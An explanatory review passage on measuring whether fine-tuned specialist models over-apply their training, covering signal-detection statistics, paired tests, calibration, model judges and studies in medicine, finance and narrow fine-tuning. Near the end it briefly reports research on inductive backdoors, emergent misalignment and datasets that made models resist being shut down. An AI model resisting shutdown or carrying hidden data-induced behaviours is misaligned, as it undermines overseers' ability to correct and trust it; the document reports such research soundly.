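A positive criterion means that a model is reluctant to use specialised knowledge. Fine-tuning has barely changed d′, but it has lowered the criterion by more than one unit. On these figures, the specialist model is readier to use its medical knowledge and no worse at telling the cases apart. The second finding is less certain than the first because 200 items of each kind do not measure d′ very precisely. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from a fall of about 0.46 to a rise of about 0.56.

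The two faults need different remedies. A model with a misplaced criterion can already tell the inputs apart and only has to apply its specialised knowledge less readily, whereas a model with low sensitivity has to learn a distinction it cannot yet make. Dong and colleagues found two models with nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a software tool. One rarely called the tool even when it should, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not, so an adjustment that helped the first would have hurt the second.

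In experiments, adding a vector to a model's internal activations moved its criterion. Training a model to imitate a copy of itself altered in this way also moved the criterion, without significantly changing sensitivity. Training on correctly labelled examples raised sensitivity too, and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to other benchmarks. The training questions asked whether a tool suited a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room, so these results are evidence about a related decision, not about specialised knowledge.

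With d′ fixed at 2.32, a criterion of zero would give the hospital's model an error rate of about 12% on both kinds of input. Cutting over-application to 5% would raise under-application to about 25%, and returning to the original model's criterion would bring back almost exactly the original model's errors. Moving the criterion alone can't bring both rates below 10%, so if the hospital needs that, it has to raise sensitivity.

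The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of input. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on factual questions and found that it did not hold for any of the three models studied. The slope relating z(H) to z(F) would be 1 if the variances were equal, but it was between 0.52 and 0.84. At a slope of 0.7, an original model made to apply specialist knowledge more readily, until it over-applied it on 20% of ordinary items, would score hits on only about 87% of specialist items. The specialist model's 93% would then be a real gain in sensitivity, which the simple formula misses.

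Testers who can read a model's answer probabilities can avoid relying on a single threshold. For each item, they subtract the log probability of the general answer from that of the specialised one. They then calculate how often a randomly chosen specialist item has a higher value than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Laubrock used this method and found that it could reveal differences even where a model gave almost every text the same final answer. Dong and colleagues point out that the criterion depends on each benchmark's mix of examples. This is true whatever the scoring method, so the hospital cannot compare its −0.32 with a figure from a different test.

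### Comparing answers item by item

Because both models answered the same items, testers can compare them one item at a time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that this is more precise than comparing two percentages, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. McNemar's test is the usual method for answers that are either right or wrong.

Let L be the number of items lost, which the original model got right and the specialist got wrong, and G the number gained, where the reverse happened. The test ignores all the other items, since those on which the models agree carry no information about a difference between them. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the version with a continuity correction:

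χ² = (|L − G| − 1)² ÷ (L + G)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose both models over-apply on the same 4 ordinary items in the invented example. Then L is 36, G is 2, and χ² is 33²/38, or about 28.7, so chance alone would very rarely produce such a rise. When L + G is small, the exact form of the test is better. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish model with a general one, uses this form. It treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

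Testers should run McNemar's test separately on the ordinary and the specialist items, because pooling them can hide over-application. If both models get the same 10 specialist items wrong, the specialist model gains 60 specialist items and loses 4. Pooling all 400 items then gives 62 gains and 40 losses, with a χ² of about 4.3, which is a significant result in favour of the specialist model.

The test also assumes that the items are independent, but five questions about "host" are related. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error three times as large on one reading test. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question but used the question as the unit of analysis. For a medical test, the natural unit is the ambiguous word. Testers can repeatedly draw words at random with replacement, keeping each word's questions together, recalculate the difference in rates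 each time, and use the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Models may also answer the same item differently when asked again. Asking several times and averaging the answers reduces this noise, but the repeated answers still count as one item. In Miller's example, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, and no number of repeats could reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to get a steadier score, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

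The test may be too small to detect harm from fine-tuning, so a non-significant result does not rule it out. By the standard formula for independent groups, a test needs about 325 ordinary items to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 8%. Pairing usually lowers that number, but 200 may still be too few. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does this calculation and most of the others described here.

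### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration matters when a hospital plans to have a person check uncertain answers, because an answer that over-applies specialised knowledge with high confidence would reach the user unchecked.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the mismatch. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

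ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. To continue the invented example, suppose the specialist model answers 150 ordinary items with an average confidence of 95% and gets 84% of them right, and answers the other 50 with 70% confidence and gets 68% right. The ECE is 0.75 × 0.11 + 0.25 × 0.02, or about 0.09. Nearly all of it comes from the 150 high-confidence answers, which no one would have checked.

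Further training often worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased ECE by 13.1%. Keng and Sun also found that their medical model was overconfident. According to *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), calibration can change considerably after one more pass through the training data, so a measurement taken halfway through fine-tuning may not hold for the finished model.

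Overconfidence on ordinary items and underconfidence on specialist ones can cancel out within an ECE bin, so each kind of item needs its own ECE. As Cacioli notes, ECE also mixes a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with its general tendency to be confident. Calibration cannot replace the over-application rate, because a model that answers every ordinary item with 50% confidence and over-applies on half of them has an ECE of zero on those items.

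### Grading free-text answers

Graders label each reply as general, specialised, both or other. Two models answering 400 short items produce 800 replies, which two people can read in a few days. Graders should not know which model wrote a reply, but they should see the two registered answers and the written boundary. Model judges become more useful as the test grows. For example, one original model, three specialist seeds and three control seeds, each answering 400 items four times, produce 11,200 replies.

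A model judge first has to be checked against human graders. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test about pancreatic cancer, had two oncology fellows grade the same sample of replies, and compared their agreement with each other to the model judge's agreement with each of them. It used Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Raw agreement would be a poor measure for a rare fault. If the humans label 3% of replies as over-applied, a judge that never uses that label agrees with them 97% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

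A judge can have a respectable kappa even if its errors all go one way. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a judge decided whether generated clinical text said that a patient had a certain diagnosis. It agreed with a human on 85% of 300 texts, with a kappa of 0.72. Yet 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong, and it missed no diagnosis that the human had found. In 15 of the 19 cases, the only evidence the judge cited was a symptom, so judges can evidently read too much medicine into a text themselves.

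The more worrying bias here is a preference for replies that sound expert, since over-applied answers often do. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), moving the label "Expert" from one of two answers to the other shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 percentage points, although the answers stayed the same. People can show this bias too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took a Polish legal exam, and their written judgments were so polished that the human jury at first thought them legally sound. The study found that none was consistent, logical and based on the right provisions. Neither experiment varied only the amount of field vocabulary, but testers can easily do so by rewriting some correct everyday answers in clinical language and some over-applied ones in plain words, then checking whether the judge's labels change.

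The specialist model should not grade its own replies. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures self-preference in medical evaluation by taking the score a model gives its own answer and subtracting the average score outside judges give the same answer. The same subtraction would show whether a judge from the specialist model's family is too lenient.

If a judge's error rates are known, testers can correct its total. Let f be the share of ordinary replies that the judge flags as over-applied, a the share of truly over-applied replies that it flags, and b the share of the other replies that it rightly leaves alone. The correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend then becomes

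corrected rate = (f + b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 33 of the specialist model's 200 ordinary replies, or 16.5%, and human labels put a at 0.75 and b at 0.98. The corrected rate is 0.145/0.73, or about 20%. The interval must also be wider, because a and b are estimated from a limited number of human labels.

Measuring a and b on one model and using them for both is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions where one was truly 4.8 points more accurate. The judge's raw verdicts put that model 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading one model than the other. A judge is likely to grade a specialist model and its original with different accuracy if the specialist's mistakes sound more professional.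 Human graders should therefore label a sample of replies from each model. If a + b is close to 1, the judge is barely better than guessing, and people will have to grade the whole test.

### When to call the test passed

Testers should set the limits before seeing any results. The specialist model in the invented example would fail the third and fourth points below.

1. The testers wrote the boundary, both registered answers for every item and the acceptable error rates before running any model.
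2. The original and specialist models answered the same items with the same prompts and settings. Any claim about the cause also rests on a control model and several seeds.
3. The upper end of the interval for over-application is below the limit. With 200 ordinary items and a limit of 5%, this allows at most 3 over-applied answers.
4. The interval for the rise over the original model excludes any increase that the hospital would find unacceptable. A non-significant McNemar's test is not enough.
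5. Under-application has fallen by enough to justify the fine-tuning, and other errors on ordinary items have not risen.
6. The specialist model does less harm than the original at the mix of inputs that the hospital really receives.
7. The result holds at every distance from the field, with each distance scored separately. Testers who run a significance test for each have corrected for the number of tests.
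8. If people will check only the uncertain answers, the model's confident answers to ordinary items are accurate enough to go unchecked.
9. Human graders have checked any model judge on replies from both models, including plain answers rewritten to sound expert.

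## What tests of specialist models have found

Hardly any published test of a specialist model would meet these nine conditions. Keng and Sun's jargon study comes closest to a direct test of over-application. The clearest before-and-after change comes from a study of financial summaries. Most other studies compare specialist models with unrelated general ones, so they can show that a specialist model has a fault but not that fine-tuning caused it.

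### The medical jargon study

Keng and Sun compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, with UltraMedical, a variant fine-tuned on medical text. They took their terms from the README collection, whose annotators marked words in sentences from patients' records that they thought were too hard for someone with at most a seventh-grade education.

The researchers then used an automatic filter to divide these terms into jargon and non-jargon. The filter scored how similar in meaning each term's medical definition was to its everyday definitions in Wiktionary, a free online dictionary. A term counted as non-jargon if any everyday definition scored at least 0.5, and as jargon otherwise. This produced 5,977 jargon entries and 2,095 non-jargon entries.

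In the understanding task, the model is given a term in a sentence from a record and must pick its definition from five options. The wrong options are deliberately close to the right one. For "aorta", they describe other major blood vessels. In the identification task, the model is again given a term in its sentence, and must classify it as jargon or not, where jargon means specialised terminology that a layperson would probably not understand. Half of the terms in this task are jargon. Guessing would score 20% on the first task and 50% on the second.

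| | Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, 1,495 items | 76.1% (interval 73.8% to 78.2%) | 74.1% (71.8% to 76.3%) |
| Identification, 2,990 items | 58.8% (57.0% to 60.6%) | 53.1% (51.3% to 54.9%) |
| Identification errors that only this model made | 197 | 368 |
| Of those, non-jargon called jargon | 1 | 367 |
| Of those, jargon missed | 196 | 1 |

The difference on understanding is small, and it shrank to 0.3 points when the researchers removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant. The difference on identification is more reliable. It was significant by McNemar's test and persisted across five versions of the prompt, where it ranged from 4.2 to 9.3 points. One version replaced the letters with "yes" and "no", so a preference for the letter A cannot explain the gap.

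The bottom two rows show that UltraMedical labelled more items of both kinds as jargon than Instruct did. The increase was 24.5 percentage points for non-jargon items and 13.0 for jargon items. In signal detection terms, UltraMedical had a lower criterion for the label, and its sensitivity also seems to have fallen. If Instruct's errors were roughly balanced between false positives and misses, as Keng and Sun describe them, d′ dropped from about 0.4 to about 0.2. Both values are very low, so neither model was good at the task.

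UltraMedical was also more confident when it was wrong. On the items that only one model got wrong, the average gap between the scores for the two answers was 3.04 for UltraMedical's errors (equivalent to about 95% confidence) and 1.64 for Instruct's (about 84%). Across both tasks, UltraMedical's accuracy fell below its confidence in the high-confidence bins, while Instruct's accuracy stayed closer to its own confidence.

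### Where the extra "jargon" answers come from

Keng and Sun also looked for the source of the bias inside the two models. A model like Llama works in layers. Each layer adds the outputs of its components to a running vector, and the last step turns the total into a score for each possible answer. Because the total is a sum, the researchers could calculate what each component added:

scores = Σ wⱼ (U · Cⱼ)

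Here Cⱼ is the output of component j, U converts it into scores for the answer letters, and wⱼ is a weight that equals 1 in an unaltered model. Each model's 1,056 components are 1,024 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 32 MLP blocks, which process each word separately.

To find which components mattered, Keng and Sun tested how well each one answered the questions alone. The same four components scored highest on understanding in both models, each within four points of the full model. On identification, the two models' top five components did not overlap, though their full rankings agreed fairly well. They conclude that medical training changed how strongly existing components act but did not move the knowledge of jargon elsewhere in the model. They acknowledge that their method measures only what a component adds directly to the answer and would miss changes that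 act through later layers.

Keng and Sun then froze both models and trained only the 1,056 weights, using 1,200 identification examples. UltraMedical's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.1%. This closes only about half of the gap to Instruct's original 58.8%, although they describe the gap as closed. The same procedure lowered Instruct's accuracy by a point, which suggests that it corrected something specific to UltraMedical. The procedure hardly changed UltraMedical's accuracy on understanding.

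In UltraMedical, the training cut the weights of one attention head in layer 30 and the MLP block in layer 29 almost to zero. Both had pushed strongly towards the answer "jargon". In Instruct, the same two components kept weights of 0.39 and 0.27. The researchers infer that medical training had amplified a bias the general model already had.

Their other results make it doubtful that these two components alone are responsible. When the researchers switched off either one in UltraMedical, so that later layers no longer received its output, identification accuracy changed by only 0.03 points. The published error counts also don't match the reported accuracy gain of 3.0 points. Reweighting corrected 270 false positives and introduced 146 new misses, which would raise accuracy by 4.1 points. Either other answers also got worse or one of the figures is wrong.

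A small correction recovered some accuracy without retraining the model, which is encouraging for developers. But the correction required labelled examples of the same task, and the model only had to choose between two letters. It is unknown whether reweighting would help a model that writes free-text replies.

A last experiment suggests that part of the bias may not be specifically medical. Nine components of Instruct ranked among the best fifty at identifying both medical and materials-science jargon, but not at answering general yes-or-no questions about a text. Used alone, one of them got 76.9% of the materials-science items right, compared with 73.9% for the whole model. Instruct seems to have had some general ability to recognise technical vocabulary without any medical fine-tuning. The researchers did not run this experiment on UltraMedical, so it's unclear whether medical training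 strengthened this ability.

### Doubts about the labels

Every non-jargon term in the study came from a list of words that the README annotators had marked as hard, so when UltraMedical labelled one of them jargon, its label matched the annotators' judgement. The filter had moved the term to the non-jargon set because its medical definition resembled an everyday one, but laypeople may still not know the word. A rare medical word would also end up in that set if Wiktionary's editors had left off its medical tag.

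The standards differ too, since the annotators had a seventh-grade reader in mind and the prompt mentions only a layperson. "Vaccination" and "tablet" look like false positives, but Keng and Sun don't say how many of the 367 terms are. Asking laypeople to label those terms in their sentences would be an easy way to find out.

Poor labels could also explain why both models did little better than guessing. Instruct scored 15 points higher on the materials-science version, whose labels came from a different source, though that version may be easier.

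Even with perfect labels, the identification task would be an indirect test of over-application. The model judges what readers understand, and a model that calls "tablet" jargon may still correctly interpret it as a pill. Every sentence also came from a clinical record, where "pill" is the right reading, so no item tests the word in an ordinary context, such as a school buying tablets for its pupils. The study is evidence that a medically trained model can too readily treat familiar words as specialised, but it doesn't show the model giving a medical answer to an ordinary question.

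The comparison also covers only one pair of models. Keng and Sun tried to fine-tune their own medical model under controlled conditions, but the results were too unreliable to use. Some feature of UltraMedical's training other than its medical content could therefore have caused the bias.

### Healthy patients and normal X-rays

A model that over-applies medical knowledge might find disease in healthy people. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested this with six models that can interpret images, using 856 chest X-rays. Of these, 153 were normal, meaning the labels taken from the radiologists' reports included no abnormality. Five of the six models invented findings in 43.4% to 89.1% of their answers about the normal images.

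All five are general models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL. The only biomedical model, BiomedCLIP, did so in just 7.6% of its answers. However, it compares the image with a fixed list of findings and names those above a similarity threshold instead of writing a report, so a high threshold is enough to stop it naming findings on normal images. On images with exactly one abnormality, 81.1% of its answers contained an error. In a second check, another model judged the answers and found severe errors in 32.8% of BiomedCLIP's answers on normal images, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.6%.

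Wang and Li did not compare any model with an earlier version of itself, so their results don't measure the effect of medical fine-tuning. They show why testers need the original model's score, though. A hospital that found its specialist model inventing findings on half of all normal X-rays might blame the fine-tuning, but general models can do the same without it.

Error rates also varied with the form of the question. One of the three prompts asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the image, which encourages speculation when the image is normal. Across all the X-rays, the five general models made errors in at least 96.5% of their answers to this prompt, and in 20.8% to 65.0% of their answers when asked about one particular finding.

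*SUP-MIMIC* (2026), a test of clinical diagnosis, found that nearly all models recognised healthy cases more reliably than diseased ones, so models don't always lean towards diagnosing disease. The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 was one of the two best at detecting disease and still recognised healthy cases relatively well.

An older study, *MedVH* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), tested a more closely matched pair, the general model LLaVA and the medical model LLaVA-Med, though it did not establish that one was the exact starting point of the other. One task paired a question about a chest X-ray with an unrelated image, such as a picture of a retina. The correct answer was the option saying that the question did not suit the image. LLaVA-Med chose it 11.0% of the time and LLaVA 1.4%, so the medical model was slightly better at noticing that the question did not apply.

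In another task, where "none of the above" was the right answer, LLaVA-Med scored 2.8% and LLaVA scored 47.8%. When Gu and colleagues relabelled the correct option in the wrong-image task as "none of the above", LLaVA's score rose sharply. LLaVA therefore seems to tend to choose that phrase whatever the question, which may explain much of the difference. LLaVA-Med was also less accurate on normal questions, so it is a poor example of successful specialisation. CheXagent, a model fine-tuned on chest X-rays, did best on the normal questions but rejected the wrong image only 15.4% of the time. GPT-4V, a general model, rejected it 97.8% of the time.

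Broader comparisons give conflicting results on whether medical models hallucinate more than general ones. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports that the median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical models, although the two groups did not differ significantly on conventional accuracy. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), medically fine-tuned models had a slightly lower hallucination rate than general ones (64% versus 67%). Both studies compare groups of models that may differ in size, age and design, so neither isolates the effect of fine-tuning.

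The same problem affects a result in *Leveraging LLMs for Mental Health* (Aggarwal, Thukral and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models judged each of 5,000 Reddit posts to be about mental health. MentaLLaMA, a mental-health model, answered yes for 85.9% of the posts, and Llama 3, a general model, for 67.7%. This gap is not clear evidence of over-application, because the posts were unlabelled and came from forums about mental health and depression, so 85.9% may be closer to the true share. MentaLLaMA was also built on Llama 2, so the test did not compare it with its original model.

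### Fixed habits in diagnosis

Psychologists use the term Einstellung effect for the tendency to stick with a familiar solution after the problem has changed. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models for it with 5,383 pairs of invented patient stories covering 49 diseases. The first story in each pair points to one disease. The second is almost identical, but with the decisive symptoms replaced so that a competing disease is the right answer. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%.

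The main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of pairs in which a model gave the second story the same diagnosis as the first, counting only pairs where the first diagnosis was correct. GPT-5 got 54.3% of the first stories right. On the matching second stories, it repeated the old diagnosis 51.9% of the time, changed to the right one 29.1% of the time, and gave some other answer in the remaining 19%. Accuracy on the first stories was low partly because the researchers deliberately chose cases in which two diseases were almost equally probable.

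| Model | First story correct | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten general models | 39.7% to 54.3% | 43.0% to 60.9% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 36.7% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 6.5% | 44.0% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 40.9% | 53.9% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 27.7% | 54.2% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 66.1% |

The average trap rate is similar for the general models (48%) and the medical ones (51%). This comparison is not very reliable, because each model's rate depends on which first stories it got right. Llama3-Med42-8B got only about 350 of the 5,383 right.

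Both general and medical models had high trap rates, but the study doesn't establish whether fine-tuning raises them. The difference between Baichuan-M2-32B and Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size with a trap rate of 43.5%, can't safely be attributed to medical training, because the study doesn't present the two as a before-and-after pair. It also doesn't include the Llama 3 or Gemma models that would serve as originals for two of the other medical models.

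The stories are also specialist inputs, since both possible answers are diseases. A model that keeps diagnosing flu when the symptoms point to a pulmonary embolism is using the wrong medical knowledge. It would be over-applying medical knowledge if it gave a diagnosis for a patient or situation where none was appropriate.

### Invented figures in finance

The clearest effect of fine-tuning comes from financial summaries. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) used a form of LoRA to train two financial versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct. The first learned from about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. The second had further training on about 500 financial questions and 2,000 arithmetic exercises. They then asked the original model and both financial versions to summarise 240 financial passages, half of which contained no absolute amounts.

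| | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, questions and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an invented sum of money, 120 passages without amounts | 0.8% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Summaries containing "USD 3.3 billion", all 240 passages | 0% | 37% | 2% |
| Summaries containing "USD 1011 million", all 240 passages | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The repeated figures suggest that the fine-tuned models had learned that a financial summary contains certain sentences with certain amounts, and wrote those sentences whatever the passage contained. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the first version's summaries and in none of the original model's.

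A developer who didn't test summaries could easily have missed this. On a five-point automatic scale, training on financial writing raised the score for extracting key points from 3.8 to 4.9 and the score for listing risks from 3.6 to 4.4, but lowered the score for summaries from 4.7 to 1.6. Poor arithmetic does not seem to be the cause. Training a separate version only on arithmetic raised its accuracy on calculation problems from 0% to 32%, counting answers within 1% as correct, but adding arithmetic to the financial training data did not stop the model from inventing amounts.

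The result for passages without amounts is especially convincing because any sum of money in their summaries must be made up. The results for the other passages are less reliable. On extracts from real company filings that contained amounts, the automatic check flagged 35% of the original model's summaries, although Li and Liu say the model had copied the amounts faithfully. Their abstract also gives an overall rate of 98% for the second financial version, but their results tables give 90.8%.

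Li and Liu trained another model on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone to find out whether the amount of training mattered. It invented sums in 64.6% of all summaries, compared with 82.5% for the model trained on 1,000 examples. This suggests that more training does not by itself make the fault worse, but the model trained on 3,500 examples also tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented figures. Li and Liu did not train a control on summaries from another field, so it's hard to know whether the cause was financial content or a small set of repetitive examples in any subject.

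How strongly this result supports over-application depends on how broadly the term is defined. A faithful summary of a passage without amounts requires only the passage, but the models added material from their training. That closely resembles over-application, and it also counts as hallucination. However, all 240 passages were financial. The test included no unrelated text, such as a football report, where mentioning operating cash flow would clearly be over-application.

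Financial fine-tuning can also help. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that the financial model DianJin-R1-7B detected errors in financial documents better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was fine-tuned from. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct, was 15.8%, compared with 9.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both scores are low, and the test contained only specialist inputs.

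### Law, code and customer support

There is less evidence from law. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports average scores of 0.37 and 0.45 for two legal models on a set of legal tasks, compared with 0.75 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model. It attributes the gap to the weaker general models on which the legal models were built, but does not test those general models separately. Even if it did, the results could not reveal over-application, because the tasks are all legal.

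A better test might use disputes about ordinary meaning, where a lawyer needs to know what the public would understand by a word. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) argues that a specialised legal model would be unsuitable for this because the answer should reflect the public's understanding, not a lawyer's. This argument is based on the purpose of the inquiry, not on a measurement of how legal training affects a model's answers. Developers could measure that effect by putting such questions to a legal model and the model it was fine-tuned from, then comparing both sets of answers with a survey of laypeople. They would need to word each question in several ways, since the study found that some general models agreed with people only under certain phrasings.

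Code is the best example of specialised training that helps elsewhere. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared four versions of each of 14 models: the original, one fine-tuned on code, one fine-tuned on ordinary language, and one fine-tuned on an equal mixture. On 64% of the natural-language tasks, the best version was one of the two trained on code. Chance would give 50%, so the advantage is modest, but there is no sign of a general loss. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that smaller training steps can avoid much of the damage to general skills. Neither finding rules out over-application on words such as "server" or "Java".

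None of these studies covers customer support, where many messages may fall outside the model's field. Suppose someone writes to a broadband company, "My daughter has lost her connection with her old friends. What can I do?" A support model that suggests restarting the router has over-applied its training. A developer could send a few dozen messages like this to the model before and after fine-tuning and count the replies that treat them as technical faults. Both versions would need the company's usual instructions, because those alone might lead the original model to assume every message is about broadband.

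## When narrow training changes answers on unrelated subjects

Those studies mostly tested medical and financial models inside their own fields. In other experiments, researchers trained a model on something very small, such as one strange sentence or a list of bird names, and then asked it about other subjects. None of these models specialises in a profession, so the results are evidence about related effects. But the researchers knew exactly which model they had started from, which was often not true of the medical comparisons.

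### One sentence about vermilion

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on single short texts, then checked whether each text's keyword appeared in unrelated contexts. The Google DeepMind researchers used another model to produce 1,320 texts, each containing one of twelve keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Some texts state plain facts, others tell invented stories or make false claims, and some are stories with their words in random order. One text says that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

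Each text had its own training run. While a model was training on general instructions or Wikipedia articles in batches of eight, the researchers replaced one example in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches with the chosen text. They then gave the model the beginnings of other sentences on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and recorded the probability of the keyword coming next. After learning the sentence about joy, the model used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water. It described the polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

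The researchers call this effect priming and measure it with a ratio:

priming score = average over the test openings of [P_after(keyword | opening) ÷ P_before(keyword | opening)]

Here P_before and P_after are the probabilities that the model gives the keyword before and after it learns the text, so a score of 1 means no change on average. In a hypothetical example, the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.00002 to 0.01 in the sentence about sand and from 0.0001 to 0.01 in the one about polluted water. The ratios are 500 and 100, and their average, the priming score, is 300.

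Even with a score of 300, the model in this example would call sand vermilion only about once in a hundred answers. The average also gives most weight to the openings where the keyword was least likely to begin with. Sun and colleagues therefore checked what the model wrote. They sampled the next ten tokens (words or pieces of words) after each opening and found that the keyword appeared more often as the score rose. In some cases it replaced an answer the model had been confident about. For example, the model's answer for the colour of sand changed from grey to vermilion.

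The researchers also took eight measurements of each text before training, including its length and readability. The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword in its original sentence. If the model already gave "vermilion" a high probability as the ending of the sentence about joy, learning the sentence caused very little priming. Priming appeared when that probability was below about 0.001, a threshold that held in all three families of models they tested. Rewriting the texts that caused the most priming to make the keyword less surprising reduced the effect, which suggests that surprise is a cause of priming. Dropping the largest weight changes after training also reduced priming.

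This pattern appears after very little exposure. In one experiment, the model saw a text only once every twenty batches, and the link between surprise and priming was clear after the text had appeared three times.

A developer could take the same measurement on a fine-tuning set by using the original model to calculate the probability of each everyday word in its clinical sentence. "Impressive" might well have a probability below 0.001 after "The findings on the chest X-ray are". But clinical notes would use such a word in thousands of different sentences, whereas the researchers repeated one text. When they trained a model on two texts with different themes together, each caused as much priming as before, but it is unclear whether that would hold for thousands of texts.

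Priming also became much weaker outside the keyword's theme. A model that had learned about vermilion was only slightly more likely to produce the word in a sentence about countries or jobs. Work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly more widely, shows a similar pattern. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the bad behaviour weakened as test prompts became less similar to the training prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve settings. Like the knowledge-editing evidence, both results support putting most test items close to the field.

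The priming study used versions of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama from 2023 and early 2024, which are now old. The Gemma and Llama models had only 2 billion and 7 billion weights, respectively. The consistency across three families is reassuring, but the 0.001 threshold may not apply to current models.

### Old bird names and the nineteenth century

In priming, the misplaced word comes from the training text. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues produced wrong answers that appeared nowhere in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with LoRA, making three passes over 208 examples. In each example, the user asks for the name of a bird species, and the answer is a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. When they asked the fine-tuned model how many states the US has, it answered 38, which was last true in 1889. It also named the electrical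 telegraph as a major recent invention.

The researchers found a similar effect with places. A model that had learned the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia answered other questions as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another model learned to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish, and then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. They examined this second model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Training had strengthened features related to Israel in general, but not features specific to Israeli food.

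Striking answers like "38" do not show how common the effect is or whether it occurs in other models. Betley and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on open models and concluded that the effect was not a quirk of GPT-4.1. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) provides much larger-scale evidence. It describes an automatic search for small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. The search targeted eight behaviours, including answering as if it were the nineteenth century.

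The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each candidate dataset of about 150 questions and answers, then asked it 75 to 96 test questions. Another model judged whether the answers showed the behaviour. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 passed a second check by a stronger judge. The researchers then fine-tuned five other models on each of these datasets. Among the nineteenth-century datasets, 85% significantly increased the behaviour in all five models, compared with 72% of datasets across all eight behaviours.

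These percentages count datasets, not answers. A dataset counted if it raised the behaviour significantly above the model's normal rate, and the resulting rates were often modest. Some datasets also lost their effect when the researchers trained on them a second time, and they note that Betley and colleagues had seen this too. The researchers deliberately searched for datasets with side effects, so a hospital can't use the total of 6,575 to estimate how likely its own data is to have one.

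The study suggests that reading the training data is a poor way to predict these changes. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers looked at samples from the datasets and tried to pick which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. They picked a behaviour that the dataset did cause in 63% of trials, but guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% on the same datasets, though much of its score came from frequently answering resistance to being shut down, which two thirds of the datasets caused. A developer therefore has a good reason to test a specialist model on unrelated subjects even if nothing in the training data looks suspicious.

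An attempt to produce the bird-name effect without fine-tuning failed. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. Facts about a famous person's life did change the model's answers to other questions, but up to 90 examples of the bird names, the Israeli dishes or the German cities caused essentially no shift. Sun and colleagues likewise found a much weaker link between surprise and priming when the text was in the prompt. The comparison with fine-tuning isn't exact, because the bird-name fine-tuning used 208 examples. Still, these results modestly support giving a model reference material in the prompt where practical, although the tests with false rules showed that prompts can mislead models too.

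### Favourite teams and political opinions

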